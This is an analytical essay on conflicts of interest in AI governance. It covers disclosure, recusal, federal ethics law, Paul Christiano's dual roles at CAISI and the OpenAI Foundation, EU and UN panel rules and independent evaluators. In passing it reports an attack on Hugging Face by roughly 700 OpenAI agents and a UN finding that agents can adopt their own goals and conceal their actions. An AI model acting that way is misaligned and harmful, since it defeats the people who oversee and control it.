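Disclosing a conflict face to face can also backfire. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice. Rejecting it could look like accusing her of bias, or like denying her the benefit she had just mentioned. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A think tank that sends a lab's director to brief officials should therefore email them the disclosure beforehand, and nobody should ask them for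 a commitment during the briefing.

### How far to discount an estimate

Suppose a legislator's aide reads that a proposed law on safety testing would cost each large lab $40 million a year. The author discloses that one of those labs pays her $60,000 a year for advice. The legislator will support the law if it costs less than $30 million. (This example is invented too.)

The aide's first thought may be that the lab dislikes the law and the author has inflated the cost. But the lab might already run such tests and want its competitors to bear the same expense, in which case it would prefer a low estimate. The author might also have overcorrected to prove her independence, or written exactly what she would have written without the fee. The aide could assign rough probabilities to these possibilities:

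| Effect of the tie on the estimate | True cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it by 60% | $25 million | 40% |
| None | $40 million | 40% |
| Lowered it by 20% | $50 million | 20% |

The probability-weighted average is $36 million, above the legislator's limit. A more suspicious aide might put 80% on the first row and 10% on each of the others. Her average would be $29 million, and the legislator would support the law. Both aides read the same disclosure, but it gave them no way to determine which probabilities to use, or whether an inflated estimate would be 60% too high or 5%. Knowing the size of the fee doesn't help much either, because people differ in how they respond to money. The students in the coin-jar experiment had an easier task because they knew for certain which way their advisers wanted to push them.

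The aide would do better to check how the author reached $40 million. If the author assumed that testing needs 80 engineers at $500,000 each, and an independent testing group can show that 50 are enough, the cost falls to $25 million whatever the author's motives were. If nobody has published such a figure, the aide can ask the institute for a second estimate from a colleague with no tie to a lab, though a small institute may have nobody else who knows the subject.

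## Recusal, and when it is not enough

Recusal means that a researcher with a tie to a lab keeps both roles but takes no part in decisions or work that involve the conflicting interest. The institute can give that work to a colleague from the start, so that readers don't have to guess how far to discount the paper. But the institute loses some of the expertise it hired the researcher for, and it loses more as the recusal covers more projects.

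### What a recusal has to specify

Suppose Maria Lindqvist, the invented OpenAI director in the sample disclosure, promises the Harbour Institute to "stay out of anything to do with OpenAI". Nobody can tell whether that includes a paper on licences for all labs, or one about Anthropic. A workable recusal starts with a written list that covers the lab itself, its main competitors and any policy that would noticeably help or hurt the lab. Someone other than Lindqvist should decide doubtful cases before the work starts.

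The recusal also has to cover information. Leaving the room for a vote achieves little if she has already read the draft and can mention her doubts over lunch. Keeping the information from her also protects her, since she can't be obliged to tell OpenAI's other directors a rival's secret that she has never heard. The institute should take her off the project's mailing list, close its folders to her and tell her colleagues not to discuss it with her.

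Someone else then has to do the work, and that person needs to know the subject and should not report to Lindqvist. A junior researcher who depends on her for promotion can guess what she would like the paper to conclude. If the institute has nobody suitable, it can pay an outsider. Dropping the project would be worse, because that is what a director who wanted to protect OpenAI would want.

Finally, the institute should record each recusal, with the date, the matter, the substitute and any slips, such as an email sent to her by mistake. If the record is still empty after two years in which the institute published five papers on OpenAI, the recusal probably isn't being followed. Weekly entries may mean that the conflict affects too much of her work for her to stay in the job.

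Even a well-kept recusal can't deal with papers that her colleagues never propose.

### Ten projects, two recusals

Suppose the Harbour Institute plans ten projects for the coming year and wants 180 days of Lindqvist's time across them. All the figures are invented.

| Project | Link to OpenAI | Days of her time wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of five labs' safety policies | Names it | 30 |
| Case study of an OpenAI model's release | Names it | 20 |
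| Survey of labs' rules on whistleblowing | Names it | 10 |
| Licences for developers of powerful models | Affects it through policy | 35 |
| Standards for outside auditors | Affects it through policy | 25 |
| Export controls on chips | Affects it through policy | 20 |
| Liability for harm caused by AI agents | Affects it through policy | 20 |
| Verification of nuclear arms treaties | None | 10 |
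| Security of undersea cables | None | 5 |
| Recruitment of engineers to the civil service | None | 5 |

A narrow recusal would keep her out of projects that name OpenAI, and a broad one would also keep her out of projects that affect the company through policy.

| | Narrow recusal | Broad recusal |
|---|---|---|
| Projects she leaves | 3 | 7 |
| Days the institute loses | 60 (33%) | 160 (89%) |
| Remaining projects in which OpenAI has a stake | 4 | 0 |

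The narrow recusal would disrupt little of her work, but it removes her from the wrong projects. An unflattering case study might embarrass OpenAI for a week, while a licensing law could delay its products for years, and she would still be helping to write the recommendations on licensing. The broad recusal solves this but leaves her to work only on subjects such as undersea cables and the civil service. Most specialists in AI policy would face a similar choice, because a lab wants them on its board for the same knowledge that their institute needs.

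The institute could also let her answer written technical questions on the four policy projects and keep her answers on file. She would not see drafts or suggest recommendations. If answering questions took 25 of the 100 days the institute wanted from her on those projects, it would lose 135 days of her work instead of 160. She could still influence a report by choosing which facts to mention, but her colleagues could at least check those facts.

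### The federal rule for officials who are also directors

Think tanks can choose how broad a recusal should be, but criminal law sets the minimum for officials of the US executive branch. Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, an employee may not participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if she knows it would affect certain financial interests. These include her own, those of her spouse and minor children, and those of any organisation she serves as a director, officer, trustee or employee. The rule therefore covers an official who sits on a lab's board, even if the lab pays her nothing. Giving advice counts as participating. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if she broke the law wilfully.

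The rule's scope depends mainly on the meaning of "particular matter". A test of one company's model clearly counts. Under the government's ethics regulations, a measure aimed at a small, identifiable class, such as the developers of the most capable AI models, also counts. A broad policy for a large and varied group, such as a national plan for science education, does not. The effect on the organisation's finances must also be direct and predictable, so an effect that depends on a long chain of guesses is not enough.

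Section 208 applies to part-time advisers from their first day as "special government employees", though some other ethics laws are more lenient towards them. The law uses that term for anyone the government expects to use for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. One exemption lets members of formal advisory committees discuss general matters that affect their outside employer only as part of a class, but an adviser on an agency's own staff can't use it. Genuine independent contractors are not covered by section 208.

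An agency can also waive the rule in writing if it decides the interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity. Anyone may ask for a copy of the waiver, which is one of the few ways outsiders can check how an agency has handled a conflict.

### Christiano at CAISI and OpenAI

SiliconANGLE reported in April 2024 that Paul Christiano had joined the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute, and he gave up his place on Anthropic's trust when he did so. But in September 2026, he kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, CAISI, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation added in a footnote that he would recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

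Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described the government post in the past tense and said he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. That makes little difference under section 208, because he is a full director of the Foundation and its financial interests, including its stake in the company, count as his. If a CAISI test delayed an OpenAI product, the Foundation would lose money.

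The recusal should also have begun before the announcement. Section 208 covers any organisation with which an employee is negotiating a future post, and the ethics regulations count an unpaid directorship as a post. The Foundation did not say when its talks with Christiano began or when his recusal started. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether he worked on OpenAI's models while discussing a seat on its board, though there is no evidence that he did.

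### Why the recusal covers OpenAI's rivals

If Christiano had withdrawn only from tests of OpenAI's models, he could still have tested its competitors' models, and OpenAI can benefit when those do badly. The government's block on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before the block began, though Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. The next set of findings might have more influence, and an OpenAI director who had worked on them would then have helped decide whether a competitor could sell its main product.

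CAISI has also assessed Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which anyone can download, and the administration has considered restricting models of this kind. OpenAI would probably benefit from such restrictions. The Food and Drug Administration, which faces a similar problem, screens its outside advisers for ties to competing products as well as to the product under review.

The other reason to exclude Christiano is confidentiality. Labs voluntarily let CAISI test their models, and Transformer points out that no law obliges them to listen to it. If Anthropic or Google feared that details of an unreleased model might reach an OpenAI director, it could share less. A broad recusal therefore protects CAISI's access to models as well as its impartiality. For this to work, Christiano must not see evaluation results either, but the Foundation's one-sentence footnote doesn't mention access to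 information.

Recusal also cannot remove what he already knows. He spent more than two years at a government institute that tested unreleased models. Federal law forbids him to disclose companies' trade secrets, but he could find it hard to ignore them when OpenAI's safety committee discusses how far ahead its competitors are.

The broad recusal has a drawback, because evaluation seems to have been a large part of Christiano's government work. The Foundation cited his work on testing frontier models as one of his qualifications. While Chris Fall was still director of CAISI, Transformer identified Christiano as the center's head of AI safety and described its staff as some of the best technical talent in Washington. But CAISI is tiny and has a budget of $10 million a year, so it would struggle to replace him.

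### The standards work that remains

CAISI also develops technical standards, and a standard can matter a great deal to OpenAI without naming the company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they take AI past successive levels of capability. It favours defining those levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. At the first threshold, the safeguards would mainly concern how easily people can monitor a model.

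If CAISI drafted a standard of this kind, the choice of measure could determine which lab reached the threshold first and had to slow down. OpenAI also wants shared standards because, it says, pausing its own training in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its directors would have a conflict of interest if they helped the government write such standards, even if OpenAI is right that the standards would make everyone safer.

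Whether such a standard is an "OpenAI-related" matter depends on how CAISI reads the phrase. The table compares that wording with section 208, and its entries are judgments, not rulings.

| Work at CAISI | Section 208 | The announced recusal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an OpenAI model | Forbids it | Covers it |
| Testing an Anthropic or DeepSeek model | Forbids it if the effect on OpenAI's finances is direct and predictable | Covers it |
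| A standard for the few developers of the most capable models | Forbids it on the same condition | Unclear |
| Basic research on detecting deception by AI models | Probably allows it | Probably allows it, unless it counts as evaluation |
| Advice on government-wide training in AI | Allows it | Allows it |

The unclear row is the important one. CAISI's standards are voluntary, so a lawyer could argue that they have no direct and predictable effect on OpenAI's finances. That argument would be weaker if Congress or the Pentagon planned to make a standard compulsory. Keeping Christiano out of any standard aimed at the leading labs would be safer, but then, much like Lindqvist after a broad recusal, he would have little left to do that needs his particular knowledge.

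Christiano also has a conflict at OpenAI, which the Foundation's footnote does not address. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If the safety committee discussed whether to let CAISI test a model earlier, or how to answer CAISI's criticisms, he would be advising both sides. It would be sensible for him to leave those discussions too.

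### Who would notice a breach

CAISI appears not to have published its own account of the recusal, so the public has to rely on the Foundation, which has an interest in making the appointment look unproblematic. The announcement did not cover who would substitute or who would decide doubtful cases, though CAISI may have settled both questions privately.

Later changes have made the recusal harder to monitor. By November 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The acting director also runs the centre's parent institute, so he may have little time to check whether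 one adviser has opened files covered by the recusal. The centre could still publish a list of recusals without releasing any test results.

It isn't clear that Christiano still works at the US AI Safety Institute. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of ARC and mentioned the institute only as a former employer. A short podcast introduction doesn't prove that he has left, but if he has, the conflict of interest on the government's side has mostly gone.

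Collin Burns's removal as director of CAISI suggests that the administration's view of lab ties depends partly on the lab. The White House removed Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A director has far more power than an adviser, which might justify stricter treatment. But a past job is usually a weaker tie than a current board seat, so concern about conflicts of interest can't easily explain why the White House removed Burns when Christiano could apparently stay.

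### The agreement Christiano signed in 2021

An employer can't write an adequate recusal if it doesn't know about all of a person's ties. OpenAI used to give departing employees 60 days to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. After the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

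In an online discussion of Christiano's appointment, a reader asked whether he had signed such an agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano replied that he had signed the standard one and had not discussed it publicly before, and that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now. Another reader had argued that the terms also barred him for life from interfering with OpenAI's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors. Christiano said he disagreed with the legal and practical analysis behind that claim, and he gave his own timeline of events.

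His lack of equity matters because OpenAI had no shares to take from him if he criticised it. The promise itself is more troubling. He joined the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test OpenAI's models, in April 2024. OpenAI began releasing people from such promises about a month later, so he was probably still bound by his when he started. He may have told the government privately, and a court might refuse to enforce such a promise against an official doing his job. But nobody had told the public about the promise, so they could not take it into account.

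Some people have defended former lab employees in policy jobs by arguing that those jobs don't involve publicly criticizing companies. This defense is reasonable for someone who studies chip exports, but less convincing for someone who helps test models, since a finding that a model is unsafe will usually be unwelcome to its developer, however it is worded.

Christiano was also silent for two years after OpenAI began releasing former employees from their promises not to criticise it. One reader took this as evidence that he might not speak out if something went wrong on the board, but later found his explanation "pretty reasonable". The concern is still fair, because as a director he has a duty of confidentiality, which could keep him quiet about OpenAI even without such a promise.

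### The dispute over taking lab seats

Christiano's appointment set off an argument among AI safety researchers about whether any of them should take such seats. One of the harshest critics, a researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley used by many people in the field, because of Christiano's influence on its strategy. The critic's argument goes roughly like this:

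1. Affiliation with OpenAI has led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with less integrity.
2. The companies building advanced AI have captured much of the AI safety field.
3. The field can't escape this unless its members describe honestly what the companies are doing.
4. By joining the board, Christiano has in effect agreed not to do so.
5. Many others follow his lead, so his silence will affect them too.

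The fourth step matters most. Toner's experience supports part of it, because she could not tell readers what she knew about OpenAI's board while she sat on it. But she still published criticism of OpenAI, so a board seat doesn't always prevent public criticism.

Another participant in the discussion argued for a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and "talk sense to them", even if they lose their public voice, while others stay fully independent. This person thought Christiano had largely stopped commenting in public when he joined the government, so he had less to lose by joining OpenAI. The proposal's weakness is that it needs enough people for both jobs. A third participant found it crazy that anyone had to choose, and couldn't think of a good substitute for Christiano among the researchers who still write regularly in public.

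Christiano's own case for joining rests on urgency. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. If he is right, even a small improvement in one lab's decisions could justify losing a good deal of independence. But independent criticism is also more valuable when the danger is greater, so the urgency doesn't settle which job he should do.

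He has since warned about the danger in terms that a director who simply wanted to promote OpenAI would hardly use. In November he told a conference in Toronto that the people in the room would most likely die in an accident caused by AI, according to a Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. One of his examples was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He also told Patel that labs should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

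The critics could reply that these warnings concern the whole industry, and that the attack on Hugging Face was already public. A harder test would come if his committee approved a release he thought was dangerous, or if the company ignored the committee. Two months is too short to learn what he would do in either case.

There is also some evidence of milder self-censorship. Readers of one of his posts discussed a note in which he apparently said he had softened the tone because he was a director. One of them thought the post was still starker than his earlier writing. He may have become both more worried and more guarded. He deserves credit for mentioning the softer tone, but readers can't tell how much he toned the post down.

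The value of the seat also depends on whether the committee has real power. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Some participants in the discussion doubted that the company would obey, and others pointed out that much of the danger arises in training and internal use, before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at those earlier stages too, but specifies only that the committee "may" oversee the resulting decisions, alongside an internal advisory group. If the committee rarely does so, Christiano will have given up some of his independence with little benefit.

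The division of labour still seems the better policy. A safety committee without anyone who understands alignment would be worse at its job, and a rule against joining labs would leave their boards to people who worry less about safety. But the policy works only if the people who join stop serving as independent judges of labs. Christiano seems to accept a similar condition, since he asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results" and said his joining was not an endorsement. Keeping a post at the government body that tests labs' models is harder to reconcile with that condition.

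### When to leave one of the roles

Recusal is a good remedy when the tie touches a small part of someone's work that a colleague can take over. Leaving one of the roles is better in these situations:

- The recusal would cover most of what the person was hired to do.
- The person runs the organisation, so every possible substitute reports to them.
- Nobody else there can do the excluded work, and the person occupies the post that a replacement would fill.
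- One role supplies secrets that would be hard to ignore in the other.
- Nobody outside the arrangement can check whether the person is keeping to it.

Jason Matheny fitted the second description when he left Anthropic's trust, because he ran RAND. When the tie is purely financial, selling the investment, as Dan Hendrycks did, can make leaving unnecessary, but a director can end her duty of loyalty only by resigning.

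Christiano's position in September fitted at least three of the descriptions. He was recused from evaluation, which was one of CAISI's main reasons for employing him. He knew things about rival labs that could matter to OpenAI, and outsiders could not check the arrangement. The government would probably have been better off if he had resigned as an adviser when he joined the Foundation's board.

The best objection is that CAISI has few people with his technical knowledge and needs all the help he can give. But it could still consult him as an outside expert, for example at a public workshop on standards, where everyone would know he was an OpenAI director and researchers from Anthropic and Google could disagree with him. CAISI would get much of the same advice without having an OpenAI director on its staff.

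Which role to leave depends on where the person is harder to replace. Someone who advises a lab for a few days a year but leads an institute's research on model testing should normally give up the advisory role. Christiano believes he can do the most good on OpenAI's safety committee, so it makes more sense for him to leave CAISI.

Some obligations continue after a person resigns. If Christiano left OpenAI's board and returned to testing models for the government, his former board seat would still count as a tie to OpenAI for a year under federal ethics rules. During that year, he would generally have to stay out of tests of OpenAI's models unless the agency authorised him to take part.

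## Rules that keep lab affiliates out of independent roles

When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he kept a government post that overlapped with it and promised to recuse himself where the two overlapped. A stricter approach is to bar people from holding two conflicting posts, even if they fully disclose the tie and carefully recuse themselves. In the United States, for example, an accountant can't audit a company while she sits on its board, even if every shareholder knows and approves.

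A rule that bars lab affiliates from a post is easy to check, because anyone can compare a lab's list of directors with a panel's list of members. Checking a recusal is harder, because it requires finding out which mailing lists and restricted folders the person could access and what they discussed informally with colleagues. But the rule shuts out people who would have judged fairly, so it makes most sense for posts that are valuable mainly because people trust the holder to be independent, such as advising a regulator on whether a lab's model is dangerous.

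### Seven parts of independence

People often call an expert independent because she passes one test, such as owning no shares. There are at least seven things to check.

| Part | What to ask | A strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the person, and who can remove her? | The lab has no say in either |
| Pay | Who pays for the work? | No fees from any lab |
| Equity | Does her household own shares in a lab? | None |
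| Funding | Who pays for her employer? | No money from labs, and a cap on donors with a stake in one |
| Past employment | How recently did she work for a lab? | A gap of two years |
| Future employment | Can a lab hire her afterwards? | Not for a year |
| Freedom to publish | Can a lab delay, edit or block her findings? | It can remove trade secrets and nothing else |

Anthropic's trustees take no equity in the company, but the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting it, and Anthropic was free to hire Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar directly from the trust. A tenured professor with no shares in a lab and no grants can still be far from independent if her contract for model access lets the lab approve her report.

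Which parts of independence matter most depends on the job. For an auditor who hopes to get next year's contract, the problem is who appoints and pays them. Someone whose job is to warn the public needs the freedom to publish above all.

### The EU's ban on employees and contractors

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, set up a scientific panel to help the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The panel can vote by majority to formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and its members can ask the Commission to demand information from a lab. A member with ties to a lab could therefore influence an investigation of that lab or its competitors.

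Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their term, from being employed by or "in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, where this could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) imposed the same condition from the day a candidate applied. "Provider" covers far more companies than the labs, so a contract with a small firm that sells hiring software could count too.

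The wording is less clear about directors and trustees. They are not employees, and an unpaid one may have no contract for her services, but she has probably signed a confidentiality or indemnity agreement, which is a contract. A trustee of Anthropic's trust or a director of the OpenAI Foundation could argue that her agreement is with the trust or the Foundation, not with the company that provides the models. The text doesn't settle whether that would exempt her, though it would be perverse to admit someone who can halt OpenAI's releases on that ground. Read literally, the wording also covers anyone who pays for a chatbot, since they have a contract with its provider, but the condition that the relationship could affect the expert's independence presumably excludes them.

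If the ban doesn't cover a director, her declaration of interests should still reveal the conflict. Applicants must declare any jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts they held in the past five years, and any part they played in an organisation's internal decisions. They must also declare research support that they or their institute received from an organisation with an interest in the panel's work, holdings of more than €10,000 of shares in a company with such an interest, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

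Answering yes does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If the Commission decides that the interest is a conflict, it can reject her or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of certain meetings, drafts or votes. So the EU bans the closest ties and uses recusal for the rest. The Commission publishes members' declarations, whereas CSET keeps its register of staff interests internal.

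The rules are weakest on what happens before and after a member's term. A researcher could apply days after leaving a lab, as long as she declared the job. Neither the regulation nor the call stops a lab from hiring her the day her two-year term ends, when she may know what its competitors have told the regulator. EU law requires her to keep that information confidential after she leaves, but she would still know it in her new job. The cooling-off period that would have delayed Cuéllar's move to Anthropic would be just as useful here.

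### The UN panel's members from industry

The United Nations was more permissive with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members write an annual report on the opportunities and risks of AI, and shorter briefs when they see a need. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members come from the private sector as well as from universities and civil society, and they must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

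Lab employees can serve on the UN's global AI panel. Malay Mail's *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists among the members Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. At a press conference, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent" and stressed that its members would serve in a personal capacity. Serving in a personal capacity means that Google can't tell Barral how to vote as its representative, though it still pays her salary.

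The question became more pressing in September 2026, when the panel published its first brief, about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. Barral works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Tadesse works for one of its largest investors. Both have a conflict of interest over a brief about OpenAI, and their employers have opposing interests.

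Barral also spoke at a panel event on the day of the brief. Asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, she answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. There is no sign that Google influenced her answer, and the panel's two chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom works for a lab, also asked for a calmer debate. But the answer suited a company that sells AI, and her listeners could not tell whether she was speaking as a scientist or as an executive.

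Letting such people in is defensible. The UN panel sets no rules and enforces nothing, and two employees among 40 members can't decide much on their own. Scientists at the companies also know things about current models that academics don't. The UN based its panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has used authors employed by ExxonMobil.

The IPCC's member governments approved procedures for handling conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so its founding document did not specify how its rules of procedure would be set. If the panel admits lab employees, it most needs a rule specifying which drafts they must stay away from.

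### The complaint about the UN panel's funders

Critics have also objected to the panel's funding and its members' ties to donors. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had left unclear how its independence was "understood, secured and demonstrated". They said it had disclosed its funders but not the amounts, the conditions or the interests of individual members. Ahmed (2026) then reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

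An admission by the UN that members have conflicts would not establish that anyone slanted the brief on OpenAI.

Bengio's position shows how such a tie can arise. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI systems. LawZero's early donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round. This creates a possible conflict, because criticism of OpenAI could help Anthropic and therefore one of LawZero's donors. But the panel also warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, which is as awkward for Anthropic as for OpenAI. Bengio was warning about loss of control well before LawZero existed, and he is one of 40 members.

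A shared donor is a secondary interest, but a weak one compared with a salary. If Tallinn's donation disqualifies Bengio, there is a stronger case for disqualifying the members from Google and Microsoft.

The UN says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity keep the panel's advice impartial. Guterres told the panel's members that their scientific independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards". The FAQ includes no promise to make the disclosures public, so outsiders have to trust that the safeguards work. The UN could answer much of the criticism by publishing the declarations, as the EU does. Few people would worry if donors with stakes in labs supplied 2% of the budget of a member's institution, but 80% would be hard to defend.

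### Who could serve on each panel

The table applies both sets of rules to people with different ties to labs. The entries for everyone except the lab employee are interpretations, since the texts don't discuss those cases.

| Candidate | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a lab | No | Yes, with disclosure |
| Think tank researcher who is a lab's director or trustee | Probably not, but the wording leaves room for argument | Yes, with disclosure |
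| Think tank researcher who advises a lab for one dollar a year | Not if the contract could affect her independence | Yes, with disclosure |
| Researcher whose think tank has a grant from a lab | Yes, unless the Commission finds a conflict | Yes, with disclosure |
| Researcher whose think tank shares a funder with a lab | Yes, probably after declaring the funder | Yes, probably after disclosing the funder |
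| Researcher who left a lab last month | Yes, after declaring the job | Yes, with disclosure |

A grant is harder to classify than the table suggests. If the lab signs the agreement with the researcher herself, she has a contract with a provider and the EU's ban may apply. If the lab signs with her institute, she only has to declare the money, even if the grant pays her whole salary.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

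In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that labs embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal use as they happen, instead of testing a model that is almost ready for release, and would therefore see some dangers a committee reviewing releases could miss.

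She would also spend every day with the people she was judging. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why it had missed so many problems at the banks it supervised, where some of its examiners worked. Beim's 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed claimed to have seen colleagues become deferential within three weeks. The examiners were paid by the public, not the banks, so a ban on fees and shares would not have helped.

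METR, the nonprofit that evaluates labs' models, is an obvious candidate for embedded work. Its financial ties to labs are limited. Donations cover its costs, and it has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its past ties are closer, since its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

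Freedom to publish has been a problem at least once. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 carried a note saying that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it because METR had seen sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of its other reports. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI had approved the text, but not whether it had removed anything. METR's access to OpenAI did not stop it from publishing an unflattering investigation of the Hugging Face attack a year later. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part.

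METR's critics make both good and bad arguments. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation, and calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator. It also objects to the chief executive's support for open borders, but that is an opinion, not a conflict of interest. Another objection is to METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government, but that money gives RAND no stake in Anthropic.

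Labs let METR in voluntarily and can stop inviting it, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. When Townhall raised the investments of METR's donors in Anthropic, METR denied having a conflict of interest. Its refusal of fees is good evidence for that denial, but METR still can't test an unreleased model without the lab's permission.

In July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed a scoring system for outside evaluators with experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would assess evaluators' qualifications and whether they are free from the lab's managerial, financial and operational influence. Scoring would treat a good evaluator with one minor tie more leniently than a ban would. But if the AI Office simply added up the points, a high score for financial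 independence could hide a disqualifying weakness, such as needing the lab's approval to publish. Setting a minimum score for each part of independence would avoid that.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

A lab that chooses and pays its own evaluator can replace them with someone more agreeable. One solution is to make all labs pay into a common fund and let a body they don't control assign the evaluators. A lab that disliked a report could then neither withdraw its money nor pick the next evaluator.

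Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar arrangement with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Other teams rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if they were accurate. In the results, published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

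The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. A second team can also measure the same chimney again and expect a similar number, whereas tests of whether an AI model would deceive its users are far less standardised, so they are harder to recheck and leave an evaluator more room to be lenient. The experiment is still better evidence than anything available on recusal or disclosure at labs, because it measured what happened when auditors stopped depending on the companies they audited.

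Pooling money from labs works only if the fees are compulsory and the labs don't run the fund. In 2002 the US Congress set up a board to inspect company auditors and paid for it with compulsory fees on listed companies. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, which has given money to CSET, also gets money from several companies, but labs founded the Forum and their support is voluntary. A grantee may be safe if it angers only one lab, but it could still lose its funding if it angers the whole industry.

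Recent proposals for auditing labs differ over who would appoint the auditors. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies, which would then certify developers that met their standards. If several such bodies competed for labs' business, each would have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to find, but a lab could still choose the registered auditor it preferred.

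In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI to promote audits of the leading labs. He and many co-authors proposed four levels of assurance, from a short review with limited access to continuous checks that should hold up even if a lab tries to deceive the auditors. AVERI does not plan to do audits itself, which removes one possible conflict. A strict rule on funding would bar it from doing them anyway, because its donors include Coefficient Giving and current and former lab employees.

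### How many experts the rules exclude

The main drawback of strict rules is that they exclude people who know the subject. If, hypothetically, 100 people in the world could competently test a new model for its most dangerous abilities, each rule a government added could rule out some of them.

| Rule | People it excludes | People left |
|---|---|---|
| No current job, seat or contract at a lab | 45 | 55 |
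| No shares in a lab | 10 | 45 |
| No job at a lab in the past two years | 12 | 33 |
| No employer whose main donor holds shares in a lab | 18 | 15 |

The rule on donors excludes more than half of the remaining experts to address the weakest of the four ties. The rule on shares excludes fewer people than it seems to, because some of the ten shareholders can sell. A sensible government would start with the rules on jobs, seats and shares, and ask experts only to disclose their donors unless one donor dominates an expert's budget.

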